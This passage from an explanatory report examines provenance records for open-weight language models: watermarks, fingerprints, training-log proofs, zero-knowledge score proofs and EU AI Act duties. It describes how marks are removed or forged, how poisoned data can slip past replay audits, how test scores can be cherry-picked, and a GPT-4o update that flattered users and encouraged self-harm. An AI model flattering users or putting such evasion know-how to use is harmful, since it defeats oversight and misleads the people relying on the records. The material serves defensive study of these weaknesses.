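Users also need to know a model's origin, because a publisher can give away only the rights it has. If someone fine-tunes Larch and releases the result under OpenMDW, the new licence doesn't cancel the terms they accepted when they downloaded Larch. Cooley advises companies to investigate the origin and licence history of weights, particularly if someone has modified them or they came through an intermediary. The Open Source Initiative's AI definition requires more background than most restrictive licences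 do, including enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

Test results need a separate record whatever the licence. Software under the MIT licence comes "as is", without a warranty, and Cooley warns that companies running open-weight models themselves may have no contractual protection against harmful or inaccurate outputs. The hospital therefore can't treat an OpenMDW or MIT licence listed on a model card as a promise that Larch will decline 94 of 100 harmful requests. It still needs a signed test result for that claim, and a new one for the fine-tuned version.

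## Whether a record survives deliberate removal or forgery

A licence notice or a signed test score can help the hospital only if it is still attached when the model arrives. Someone who wants to hide that a model is Larch-8B can delete the model card and the signature in seconds, then change any number in the weight file. A watermark or a lineage test might still identify the model. But someone could also use these techniques to falsely claim another developer's model, so a mark has to resist forgery as well as removal.

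### Marks against a determined remover

Most tests of watermarks use ordinary changes such as fine-tuning and quantization that aren't meant to remove the mark. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025) tried deliberate removal and defeated all ten schemes they tested while keeping the models useful. For eight schemes, all of the owner's checks failed. They had the least success against a scheme that places a statistical pattern in the model's text on chosen subjects, where 65 per cent of the checks failed.

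Some of the ten schemes used secret prompts like the hedgehog ones. Two others looked for prompts to which a model already gives a distinctive answer, so they planted nothing. The remover had the weights and knew how each scheme worked, but didn't know the owner's secrets and had no other model of equal quality to use. The owner could only send questions to the suspect model.

The study therefore leaves out marks that a checker reads directly from the weights, but these have fared poorly too. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which researchers easily removed the kind of mark that Uchida and colleagues introduced.

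### Later defences and what they assume

*iSeal* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps part of the secret outside the model. A separate program with a secret key scrambles a text, and the developer trains the model to recover the original. In a dispute, a judge sends the suspect model a scrambled text and accepts the developer's claim if the answer is similar enough to the original. A thief who has only the weights can't study the scrambling program. The team reports a 100 per cent success rate on 12 language models against more than ten attacks.

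This design needs an honest registration authority to choose the key and the texts, and an honest judge to run every check. The proof that a few examples don't reveal how the scrambling works assumes the program is linear, and covers nonlinear programs only by approximation.

A rival team, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), got much worse results in *From Bits to Beliefs*. iSeal identified none of the 12 merged models they tried and scored only 10 per cent on one unmodified model. The 10 per cent score may mean that their copy of iSeal wasn't working as its designers intended, but it also means that the reported 100 per cent needs independent confirmation.

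Hong and colleagues propose a different scheme, SimPrint, in which the checker asks the model 192 ordinary factual questions with two possible answers each. The developer edits the model's answers to about 96 of them, so that all 192 answers together encode a 64-bit identifier. The checker groups the answers into 24 blocks of eight and can still recover the identifier if up to eight blocks are wrong. Recovery succeeded after every kind of fine-tuning, merging, pruning and quantization in the main tests. However, many of the edits presumably change a right answer to a wrong one.

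These tests assumed that the remover didn't know the questions and made only standard changes. *SEAL* (2025), another recent watermark for language models, assumes that the attacker has all the parameters but, again, makes only standard changes. The ten earlier schemes failed against attacks designed for their specific weaknesses, and these experiments didn't test either defence against such attacks.

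### A proof that removal ruins the model

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, give a formal definition of an unremovable mark. It takes the form of a game:

1. The developer draws a secret key.
2. The developer marks the original weights with it.
3. The remover receives the marked weights and produces a new version.
4. The remover wins if the new version has no detectable mark and its loss of quality, compared with the original, is within a set limit.

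A mark is unremovable if every remover with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of winning.

Their own mark uses the biases in a model's last layer, which are numbers that make each token in the vocabulary more or less likely. As in GaussMark, the developer adds a normally distributed random number to each, here with standard deviation ε, and keeps the list of shifts, Δ, as the key. To check a suspect, the developer subtracts the original biases x from the suspect's biases c and compares the difference with the key:

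(c − x) · Δ ≥ τε²n

Here n is the number of tokens, τ is a threshold, and the dot means multiplying the values at each position and adding the results. The check also requires the suspect's biases to be reasonably close to the marked ones. If the shifts are 0.01, −0.02, 0 and 0.01, an unmodified marked copy scores 0.0006 and the original scores 0.

The proof is easiest to follow geometrically, with each full set of biases as a point in n-dimensional space. The check's boundary lies between the original and the marked version, at right angles to the line joining them. Someone who knew where the original was could cross the boundary by moving a short distance toward the original. But someone trying to remove the mark knows only the marked point, and the original could lie in any direction from it.

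In a space with n dimensions, a step in a random direction typically covers only 1/√n of its length along any particular line. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that is 1/316. The mark has a length of about ε√n, so the remover has to move roughly √n times as far, a distance of about εn. The theorem uses a slightly shorter distance, of the order of εn/√(log n), so that the chance of success is negligible rather than just small. A version that far from the original counts as poor quality.

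The result depends on these assumptions:

- After seeing the marked biases, the remover's uncertainty about the original follows a normal distribution centred on the marked biases, with standard deviation ε.
- Distance from the original biases is a fair measure of lost quality.
- For detection from text alone, the remover changes only the last layer's biases. Christ and colleagues argue that someone who succeeded with other changes could use the result to learn suitable bias changes, but they leave the proof to future work.
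- The text contains enough different tokens, often at points where several next tokens are about equally likely. Short factual answers may not qualify.

Christ and colleagues tested the mark on two models from Meta's OPT family, with answers of about 300 tokens. The strongest attack they considered reduced detection to 50 per cent only when the quality score had fallen to 0 out of 100, compared with about 60 for unmarked text. But the theorem applies as n and the length of the text grow, and guarantees little for short answers. With ε at 0.3, the bound on missed detections is informative only above about 125 different tokens, and most answers in the experiments had fewer than 100.

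### Whether real holders fit the assumptions

Christ and colleagues acknowledge that no mark can stop someone who knows enough to train a good unmarked model. Someone with that knowledge has less reason to steal Larch, so this exception alone would do little harm. The harder cases involve people who couldn't build Larch but know more than the theorem assumes an attacker knows.

For example, the company may have published an unmarked test version of Larch a month earlier. Its biases would give someone trying to remove the mark a good estimate of the original ones. Two business partners whose copies carry different marks could also learn something by comparing them. Even a stranger without either advantage can download other strong open-weight models and learn from them what good text looks like.

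Distance from the original weights is also a doubtful measure of quality, because fine-tuning can move a model's weights a long way and make it better at the user's task. The theorem rules out good unmarked models near the original, but someone might reach one farther away.

The proof therefore applies most convincingly to a casual holder who has a single marked copy, little data and no related models. That describes many people who download a model, but probably not the firms a developer would most want to sue. Practical schemes seldom offer even a proof this limited. *OpenStamp*, for instance, leaves detection with statistical guarantees to future work.

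### Why distillation is a separate problem

The theorem doesn't cover distillation, because its removal game starts from the marked weights and distilling Larch trains a student model with its own weights. Comparing the student's biases with the original's therefore can't reveal the mark. The student is also unlikely to learn Larch's responses to secret prompts, though it can pick up a pattern in Larch's writing.

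Christ and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained on marked text produced marked text. But the mark was much harder to detect than in text from a program that adds it directly, and in one study fine-tuning removed it.

Some developers design marks to pass into student models, which are trained on the marked model's answers. *DeepTracer* (2025) describes one such mark for image classifiers. After a thief trained students this way, the mark's success rate in them was 95 to 100 per cent on three datasets. A counterfeit mark that the thief had planted before copying had success rates of only 11, 10 and 1 per cent, roughly what guessing would give with ten, ten and a hundred classes. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, so these results may not apply to language models.

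### Two claims to one model

*A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks* (2020) lists three kinds of forgery. A forger can recover the owner's mark and claim it as their own, add a second mark, or point to something in the model that happens to behave like a mark. The owner's mark may still be detectable in each case, but a court can no longer tell whose claim is right.

If a mark is simply a pattern added to the weights, a rival can forge a competing claim to the model. Suppose Larch's four original weights are 0.12, 0.07, 0.33 and 0.08, and adding the company's key gives the published weights 0.13, 0.05, 0.33 and 0.09. The rival invents a pattern, 0.02, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.01, and subtracts it from the published weights. He presents the result, 0.11, 0.04, 0.34 and 0.10, as his unmarked original. Both parties now have an "original" and a key that add up to the published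 model.

Guo and colleagues expect their own watermark to handle this case because the company's mark remains detectable in the rival's invented original. They say the dispute depends on who can supply a truly unmarked original and a version with only one mark. With the simple pattern above, however, the scores alone can't settle the dispute, because the rival can make the same argument. When he compares the company's true original with his invented one, his pattern scores 0.0008, more than the 0.0007 it scores in the published model.

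Passports don't reliably prevent false claims either. Liu and colleagues cite a study that made a second working passport without spoiling the model's performance.

### Finding a mark that nobody planted

A claimant may be able to forge a record without changing the model. In SimPrint, a secret seed determines which answer to each question counts as 0 and which as 1. Someone who chooses the seed after questioning an unmarked model can assign each answer the bit he needs, so that the 192 answers encode his name. Error correction doesn't prevent this, because the encoded name contains no errors. Hong and colleagues calculate that an unrelated model would match by accident about twice in 10³³ tries, but this figure applies only if the claimant fixed the seed beforehand. Christ and colleagues prove a guarantee against false matches under the same condition, since they assume that the key is drawn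 independently of a given model.

Methods that plant nothing in the model are also vulnerable to forgery. *FIT-Print* (2025) finds existing methods vulnerable to false claims, which it defines as registering fraudulent test samples that pass the ownership check on an independent developer's model. Xiong and colleagues note more broadly that anyone with access to a model can extract its distinctive features and claim the model as their own. A lineage test on the weights is less vulnerable, since a forger would struggle to produce a model that matches Larch without starting from Larch. But the forger could alter Larch slightly and present the result as its ancestor.

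In *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, An LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, Microsoft researchers Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2024) limit a developer's choice of secret question-and-answer pairs by deriving the answers from the questions. They hash each question together with the whole list of questions and 256 possible answers. The last byte of the hash selects the answer the developer must train into the model, so changing one question changes the required answer to every other.

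Their rule accepts a claim if two of ten answers match. They estimate that an unmarked model gives any one required answer less than once in 1,000 tries, and that it would pass the check by chance about once in 22,000 claims. That is low for a single claim, but a claimant could test 22,000 lists of questions and expect one to pass. Requiring five matches would raise the number of lists to about four trillion, but the check would then fail sooner when fine-tuning has damaged the mark.

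### Commitments made before release

A dated commitment, like the one Adi and colleagues use for their secret images, guards against most of these tricks. Before release, the company hashes its identifier, secret seed and a random number together, and deposits the hash with a trusted timestamping service. The random number stops others from testing guesses about the seed against the hash. With an identifier of 64, a seed of 17 and a random number of 905, the toy hash is 936. In a dispute, the company reveals the three values, and the judge recalculates the hash and checks its date before querying the suspect model.

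The commitment should cover the detection method, the threshold and a hash of the reference model as well as the secret. Otherwise a claimant could try several thresholds and report the one that works. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025), a paper on marking networks that process graphs, recommends committing to all four.

Experts differ on whether dates can settle an ownership dispute. Russinovich and colleagues would decide in favor of whoever can show a valid mark on the earliest public version. If the makers of Larch and of the customer-service version both claim a later model, Larch's maker wins by showing that its mark was already in the customer-service version. According to the graph-network paper, an earlier timestamp alone is insufficient, and the result would be inconclusive if both claims pass.

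Liu and colleagues support the more cautious view. They prepared test images that caused models they had never seen to make predictable mistakes, so a claimant could commit to the images before the target model existed. At the threshold they consider most realistic, false claims succeeded against every scheme they tested. An Amazon face-analysis service gave the predicted wrong answer on 68 per cent of the images, above the realistic threshold of 42 per cent for one scheme. They tested only image models.

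A judge can counter such claims by training several independent models and rejecting any evidence that also "identifies" them. The judge could instead choose the secret inputs, but developers who plant marks would then have to involve the judge before each release, even though most models never cause a dispute. Training independent models does not help if the target model was released without a dated commitment, because a claimant can tailor the evidence to that model alone. In 2023, Liu and colleagues knew of no model with a timestamp.

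### How proving ownership can use up the secret

A language model's secret prompts, like the secret images of Adi and colleagues, lose their value once the company has shown them in court. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) advise developers to assume the worst case, in which a secret becomes public, and therefore useless, after a single test.

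One defense against leaks is to plant many more secrets. Researchers put 24,576 into a Llama model with 8 billion parameters without degrading its performance, enough for more than 2,400 checks at ten secrets per check. But a large supply protects only against leaks of individual secrets. A later removal study exploited features that the secrets had in common, and this type of mark was among the eight that failed completely.

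If the company commits to all of SimPrint's questions with one hash, opening that commitment in public exposes the whole mark. It could instead commit to separate batches and open one at a time, or show the secrets only to an independent auditor. Under iSeal, the judge holds the texts and uses a new one for each dispute.

A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing why, would avoid disclosing the secret input. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) explains that *ZKROWNN* turns the model's calculation on that input into a form suitable for such a proof. Anyone can then check that the model gives the owner's signature without learning the input. The calculation requires the suspect's weights, though, so this works for a renamed download but not for a model on a remote server. The proof also doesn't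 show when the owner chose the secret, so the company would still need a dated commitment.

### The five approaches compared

The table assumes that the holder is free to modify the model, except in the last column, where the weights stay encrypted.

| | Labels | Signatures | Weight watermarks | Lineage tests | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate deletion | Takes one command | Takes one deleted file | Skilled removers have defeated most tested marks | No record to delete; removers have evaded tests based on answers, and there is less evidence on tests of weights | Holds while the keys, software and chips stay secure |
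| Forgery | Anyone can write a false one | Hard without the signer's key | Possible without a dated commitment, and sometimes with one | Hard to fake a match in the weights, but a match doesn't show which model came first | Hard without the keys of the developer or the chip |
| Fine-tuning | Kept only if someone copies it | Needs a new signature | Secret prompts often last; text patterns fade | Usually still matches | Possible only in approved software |
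| Adapter | Kept only if someone copies it | Still valid for the base; the adapter needs its own | Stays in the base weights; behaviour may change | Base weights still match | Possible only in approved software |
| Merging | Needs copying from every parent | Needs a new signature | Often weakened | Often matches, but little evidence on even merges of unrelated models | Possible only in approved software |
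| Quantization | Conversion may lose part of it | Needs a new signature | Usually lasts, depending on the method | Should still match, since units keep their order | Possible only in approved software |
| Pruning | Kept only if someone copies it | Needs a new signature | Often lasts if pruning is moderate | Can still match, even after removal of whole layers | Possible only in approved software |
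| Distillation | Kept only if someone copies it | Needs a new signature | Text patterns may pass on; other marks usually don't | No match in weights if the student started afresh; answers are ambiguous | The student has no lock |
| Whose cooperation it needs | Everyone who passes the model on | Each signer, and users who check | The developer before release, and often a trusted judge | Someone with access to both models, and sometimes the parent's training data | The developer, key service, chip maker and customer |

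## Whether a record about training or evaluation is true

A signature on Larch-8B's training record proves that the company made the statement, and a watermark can show that the company planted the mark. Neither shows whether the company filtered out the texts on making pathogens. Similarly, an example of a signed training record in Sharif's draft standard includes the field "all_licensed: true", but this is only the issuer's assertion. To find out whether such a claim is true, someone has to check the training run or the test behind it.

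### Replaying parts of a training run

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposes that developers keep a log of training that others can check. The developer saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, at regular intervals. The log also records which examples were used at each step, hashes of those examples, and settings such as the learning rate. The developer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and can add a timestamp.

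The verifier loads one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the results. Suppose Larch's four sample weights are 0.10, 0.05, 0.35 and 0.06 at one checkpoint and 0.12, 0.07, 0.33 and 0.08 at the next. The verifier's repeat gives 0.121, 0.070, 0.329 and 0.080. Small differences like these are normal because hardware adds noise to training. The repeated weights are about 0.0014 from the logged ones, compared with a distance of 0.04 for the whole update, so a verifier with a tolerance of 0.004 would accept the step. To save work, the verifier repeats only the largest updates in each pass through the data, since Jia and colleagues expected faked logs to contain unusually large jumps.

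The researchers who proposed proof-of-learning argued that faking a training log would take at least as much computation as training the model. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that this is wrong by producing false logs that passed verification with a fraction of the computation. An earlier group had reached the same conclusion, but a verifier could block its one working attack with stricter settings. The newer attacks worked across settings. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can design a provably robust check of this kind without a better understanding of how training behaves, partly because nobody can say exactly how much two honest runs can differ through noise alone.

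Even a log that replays correctly may not identify the data a model was trained on. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how to replace training examples with others while keeping the updates almost identical. Larch's maker could in principle train on the unfiltered texts and then produce a log that replays correctly on filtered data.

### Checking which data went in

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a way to fix the order of the training data, which makes it much harder to substitute a false dataset later. The developer hashes every training text, then hashes the results together with a random number to get a seed. The seed determines both the starting weights and the order in which the model sees the texts. Changing one character in one text gives a different seed and an unrelated order, so a false dataset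 devised after training won't fit the checkpoints.

The verifier then tests whether the checkpoints match the claimed order. Like the lineage test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, this relies on the fact that a model fits recently seen text slightly better than other text. For a text d and weights W, the test calculates

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. Suppose the average loss on held-out texts is 3.10, and a text from the seventh segment of training has a loss of 3.08 at checkpoint 6 and 2.95 at checkpoint 7. M rises from 0.02 to 0.15 just when the company says Larch saw the text. An invented checkpoint would lack this jump.

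Checking 1 per cent of the data this way takes about 1.3 per cent as much computing as the original training. On GPT-2, the tests could detect when a developer had left out as little as 5 per cent of the data it claimed to have used in a segment. They can't detect secret additions, because the verifier doesn't know which extra texts to look for. Replaying the affected segment would expose an addition, but a developer who adds a modest amount to a few segments will probably avoid detection. The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which Composer 2 went through, because the developer doesn't know that data in advance and so can't fix its order. The verifier also needs access to the data, weights and code.

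Other researchers bring the auditor in earlier or have them repeat more of the work. *PoTS* (2025) has the auditor repeat steps during training and raise an alarm if the developer's weights differ from the auditor's by more than random variation explains. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) has a trusted auditor repeat the training. In one comparison, the training took 11 seconds and the audit 13.5. Repeating the training costs little for a small network, but for Larch it would mean paying for the training twice.

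*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes the most practical design so far, a program added to the developer's own training software. At every update, the program records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after, plus a hash of the data. It also immediately replays a random sample of updates. For a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 19 per cent longer and used at most 11 per cent more memory. When the program replayed 1 per cent of updates, it caught nearly all attempts to add, remove or swap enough data to matter.

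Those tests spread the cheating evenly over the run. Sharif cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise a model of any size. If a developer put one in each of 250 updates, a replay of 1 per cent of the updates would miss all of them about 8 per cent of the time. If the developer put all 250 in ten updates, the replay would miss them about 90 per cent of the time, though it's unclear whether they would still have the same effect.

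Liu and Sharma must also assume that the developer can't forge, extract or alter the recording program, which runs in disguised form on the developer's own machine. If the verifier has the training data, their system can show that a particular text was absent from training, which Sharif's format can't. The hospital has only Larch's weights, so it would still need an auditor to check the claim about pathogens.

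### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof would let the company keep its data secret from the auditor as well. The company first commits to the weights, the data and the intermediate results, so it can't change them later. It then reduces a claim about billions of numbers to a claim about one. Suppose the claim is that Larch's four sample weights, in hundredths, add up to 60:

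1. The company arranges them in two rows, 12 and 7 above 33 and 8, and gives the row totals, 19 and 41. The verifier checks that these add up to 60.
2. The verifier numbers the rows 0 and 1 and picks a random row number, say 3. A straight line from 19 through 41 reaches 85 at row 3.
3. The company extends both columns in the same way and gives row 3 as 75 and 10. The verifier checks that these add up to 85.
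4. The verifier picks a random column number, say 2. A straight line from 75 through 10 reaches −55 there.
5. The company proves from its commitment that the value at row 3, column 2 really is −55.

If the company claimed a total of 61, it would have to give a false row total. The line would then be wrong at almost every row the verifier might pick, and the company would have to give more false numbers to hide the first, until the last one did not match the commitment. Each round halves the number of values left to sum, so a sum of 8 billion numbers takes 33 rounds. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this method, called sumcheck, as one of three building blocks of such proofs, along with commitments and lookup tables for functions like softmax. Real systems also hide the intermediate totals.

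Checking such a proof takes little computation, but producing one takes a lot, particularly for training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training runs for a long time, often involves randomness and builds each step on the last. In 2023, *zkDL* took less than a second to prove an update, but for a network of only 10 million parameters. In another system, Kaizen, each proof also confirms the one before it. According to *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), the final proof therefore does not grow with the length of the run. Kaizen still takes about 15 minutes to prove each step for a network of similar size.

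The largest language models for which anyone has proved training steps have 13 billion parameters. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reached this size by proving only the training of an adapter, which leaves the base weights fixed. For models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step on a single example took 122 to 249 seconds on one GPU, and the commitments took another 156 to 554 seconds. Verification took less than four seconds. According to Xia and colleagues, the proof takes about a thousand times as long as the training step.

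Suppose someone made the customer-service version of Larch by training an adapter on 20,000 chats, one chat per step. At 200 seconds per step, the proofs would take about 46 days on one GPU, not counting the time for the commitments. That might be acceptable for a valuable product. But if Larch's original training took 30 days, and proving it also took a thousand times as long as the training itself, the proof would take about 82 years on the same machines.

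A finished proof would show that the company trained Larch in the stated way on the committed data. It wouldn't show where the data came from or what was in it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, which lets auditors later request other calculations on the committed data and weights. An auditor could ask how many documents a pathogen filter flags, though the count would be only as accurate as the filter.

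### Proving a test score

*Laminator* (2024) and *Attestable Audits* (2025) propose that the protected hardware that releases keys for encrypted weights also certify test results. The protected area loads Larch, the questions and a scoring program, runs the test, and signs the result together with a hash of each of the three. The signed statement might list hash 250 for the weights, 417 for the questions and 608 for the scoring program, along with a result of 94 out of 100.

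Xia and colleagues call this kind of hardware fast, but users have to trust the chip maker, the software in the protected area, and the scoring program. If the scoring program counted every answer containing "sorry" as a refusal, the hardware would still sign the inflated score.

Zero-knowledge proofs don't rely on the chip maker. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the company commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test texts, so it can't train the model on them. It then proves the score without revealing the weights. After a separate commitment that the company can reuse, proving takes an estimated 41 to 59 seconds per 512-token text for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. At 131 seconds each, 100 texts would take less than four hours. Verification takes less than half a second. These times are sums of measurements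 of separate operations on artificial inputs, so a complete proof could take longer.

However, the system measures the probability the model assigns to a given text, such as a standard refusal, and doesn't have the model generate an answer. It also runs on a copy of the weights rounded to integers, which may behave slightly differently from the published file.

Proving written answers takes more work, but it is rapidly getting faster. Xia and colleagues list a vendor's reported proving speed of 53 tokens a second for Gemma 4, a model with 31 billion parameters, on one GPU. At that speed, proving 100 answers of 200 tokens each would take a little over six minutes.

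A judge, possibly a person, still has to decide whether each answer counts as a refusal. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that no general method can give zero-knowledge proofs for every calculation that depends on an outside source such as human judgment. Such proofs become possible if the source signs each of its answers. For Larch, the proof would then show that the company correctly counted the judge's signed verdicts, but users would still have to trust the judge.

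A company can also mislead with a proven score by choosing which score to publish. If Larch refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests overall, it will refuse at least 94 requests in about 12 per cent of random sets of 100. A company that tested it on five sets and published only the best score would report 94 or more nearly half the time. Letting the auditor choose the questions, as Liang and colleagues do, prevents this only if the company can't discard an audit it dislikes.

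### What a derivative can inherit

If all four of Larch's records are true, someone who publishes a derivative can carry over parts of them but has to add to some and repeat the test. The derivative also needs a fifth record stating its parentage.

| Record | What carries over | What the derivative's maker has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Parentage | The parent's identity and hash | The new hash and the operation, with every parent of a merge |
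| Training record | The parent's history | Any new data, and the history of any other parent |
| Licence | Duties that extend to derivatives | The terms of any other parent |
| Intended use | Warnings, until someone has grounds to lift them | The new purpose |
| Test result | Only a link to the parent's result | A new test of the exact weights |

A publisher who copies a model's whole training record to a descendant may turn a true statement into a false one. "Trained on Wikipedia" remains part of every descendant's history, but "no texts on making pathogens" is true of a merged Larch only if it is also true of the other parent's training data and any later training data.

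Jia and colleagues require a developer who starts from an existing model to supply that model's training log as well as the new one. Otherwise, a thief could train a stolen model for a few steps and claim that the stolen weights were a lucky starting point. But an honest developer is more likely to fail verification when the chain of logs is long. If each honest log passes 95 per cent of the time, three independent logs all pass only about 86 per cent of the time.

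The maker of the customer-service Larch copied the model card, so the page still displays a safety score of 94 out of 100. The company measured that score on weights with the toy hash 250, but the fine-tuned weights have the hash 388. The hospital's engineer would see the mismatch if she compared the hash in the company's signed result with the file's hash, but someone who reads only the page would not.

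The parent's score of 94 isn't a safe estimate for the new version. Casper and colleagues cite research in which harmless fine-tuning brought out harmful behaviour in models that had been relatively safe. Suppose a new test finds that the customer-service version refuses only 71 of 100 requests. The page should give 71 for weights 388 and link to the parent's 94 for weights 250. If nobody has repeated the test, the page should show "not tested", so the hospital knows it needs to run one.

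Mistakes are easier to make with adapters because the base file doesn't change. The engineer could confirm that the base file's hash is 250, find a valid signature on the 94, and then load an adapter that makes Larch answer everything. A test result for an adapter therefore needs to include the hashes of both the adapter and the base file.

A new test also has to be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. If the original model refused 94 of 100 requests and the fine-tuned version refused 88 of a separate 100, the difference could easily be chance. Even if fine-tuning had changed nothing, a gap of at least six points in either direction would arise about one time in seven. With 940 and 880 refusals in two sets of 1,000, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

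### Findings signed by named third parties

Repeating the test is a less expensive way to check an open-weight model's score. Anyone can download Larch, so an outside laboratory can run the test again and sign its own result. The laboratory can keep the harmful requests private and use human judges. A test of 100 requests takes very little computing, and the hospital needs no new technology beyond a signature check. Proofs that hide the weights add little because the weights are already public.

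The hospital has to trust the laboratory, which might make mistakes or depend on the company for income. A second laboratory can test the same file and publish a different result, which makes errors easier to find. Coverage is the harder problem, because laboratories may test Larch-8B, but few will test a fine-tuned version that one person uploaded last week. That person can sign their own test, and a reader can give it less weight than an independent one.

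Third parties can do less to verify the training record, because downloading Larch doesn't give them the training data. They need the company's cooperation, and a careful auditor would sign only a limited finding, such as that 1 per cent of the logged updates replayed correctly and that a named filter found no pathogen texts. Combining a log like Liu and Sharma's with such an auditor seems the most realistic option for a model of Larch's size. Zero-knowledge proofs would be worth using mainly where the two sides can't agree on an auditor. Choi and colleagues mention countries that don't trust each other's claims about military AI, and such countries might accept a proof that neither side has to take on trust.

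## What binding would change in the governance of open-weight models

Even if Larch-8B's records survive every copy and are all true, they affect governance only if somebody acts on them. The people who might do so want different things. A hospital wants to follow the rules, while a regulator wants to find out where a harmful model came from and to stop the person misusing it.

### Complying, tracing and stopping

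The hospital is the easiest to help. Its lawyers need the licence and its safety staff need the test score for the exact file, so a label and a signed result meet most of its needs. A watermark adds little, because neither the hospital nor Larch's maker is hiding anything. A lineage test becomes useful when the hospital buys a finished product, since the seller may not name the model it was built on. For example, a customer who read only Cursor's launch announcement for Composer 2 wouldn't have known that the model came from Kimi K2.5.

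A developer who finds a fault wants to reach everyone who built on the model. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. As Casper and colleagues point out, OpenAI can't do the same for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. The next best option is to warn users. Larch's maker could write to everyone who named Larch as a base model, and a hub could run a lineage test to find others who built on it. The hospital's servers could compare the hash of their file with a public list of known faults every night. None of these warnings would reach someone running a renamed, quantized copy in private.

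An investigator starts with a harmful model and tries to trace its origin. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. A watermark or a lineage test could show which base model a tool came from, but not who modified it, since everyone downloads the same file. The match would therefore help less in a prosecution than in judging the base model developer's precautions, such as whether it had filtered its training images.

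Someone determined to misuse a model already has weights that run without any record. Encryption can stop them, but the release is then no longer open-weight. Other kinds of binding can at most make them more likely to be caught, a risk that matters to a company with a reputation but hardly at all to an anonymous stalker.

| Binding | Helping a willing firm comply | Tracing a model | Stopping a determined misuser |
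|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Most of what it needs | Only where someone declared the parent | No effect |
| Signatures | Link a licence or test result to exact files | Identify unmodified copies | No effect |
| Weight watermarks | Little | Can find undeclared copies until someone removes the mark | May deter a known company |
| Lineage tests | Check a supplier's account of its model | The best tool for undeclared derivatives, if the weights are available | May deter a known company |
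| Encrypted weights | Enforce some conditions automatically | The key service knows which machines have access | Can work while the keys, software and chips stay secure |
| Licences | Tell its lawyers what to do | Give the developer a possible claim after a match | Little, unless a court can reach him |

### What developers report

Developers say very little about the methods that would help with tracing. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports and model cards for ten model families, looking for safety measures specific to open weights. They chose the most downloaded family from each of the ten most downloaded organisations on Hugging Face that had released a general-purpose language model in 2025. The families included Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and gpt-oss. Six of the ten developers described filtering or choosing training data for safety, and one described tests of harmful fine-tuning.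 None mentioned watermarks, lineage tests or proofs of training, and neither did the reports on a group of image and video models that people often use for deepfakes.

Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" doesn't mean "not implemented". For example, NVIDIA signs the models on its own hub, but the survey records no mention of provenance for its Nemotron-Nano family. Signing may fall outside the survey's category, which covers methods for identifying a model or proving how it was trained. A developer who had secretly watermarked a model would also have a reason not to mention it.

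The survey shows that a buyer reading the documentation of the most downloaded models in October 2025 would have found no mark to check for. It can't show what developers have adopted since. Casper and colleagues think private companies have limited incentives to develop such safeguards. For tracing in particular, the developer does the work, while regulators, researchers and users of other people's derivatives get much of the benefit.

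### Duties and exemptions in the EU's AI Act

Legislation could change those incentives. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give companies that build on the models the information they need. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.

Article 53 lifts the first two duties for open models. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, under a licence that lets people use, change and share it freely. A research-only licence wouldn't qualify. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", and any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to be one.

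Larch-8B is far too small for that category. With a qualifying licence, its maker would have to provide only the copyright policy and the training summary. The hospital can't learn the model's training history or test results from the weights, although the exemption is justified on the grounds that people can examine an open model for themselves. Under the exemption, the maker doesn't have to write down some of the facts that a provenance record would hold. The Act also requires only that the summary be public, so a re-uploaded copy of Larch can lack it.

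Under guidelines the European Commission issued in July 2025, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Those duties cover only the modification. If Larch was trained on 15 trillion tokens and its customer-service version on another 20 million, the fine-tuning took about a millionth of the original computing, and whoever fine-tuned it would have no duties under these rules. Cursor says its own training for Composer 2 took about three times as much computing as the training of Kimi K2.5. If so, Cursor would probably count as the provider of a new model in the EU.

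Almost all derivatives on a hub presumably fall below the threshold, so the Act places few documentation duties on the people who, according to the licence audits, most often lose the records. But modifiers can take on other duties through the products they build. A company that turns Larch into a system for triaging emergency patients, for example, would become the provider of a high-risk system once the Act's rules for those systems apply.

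### The code on marking AI-generated content

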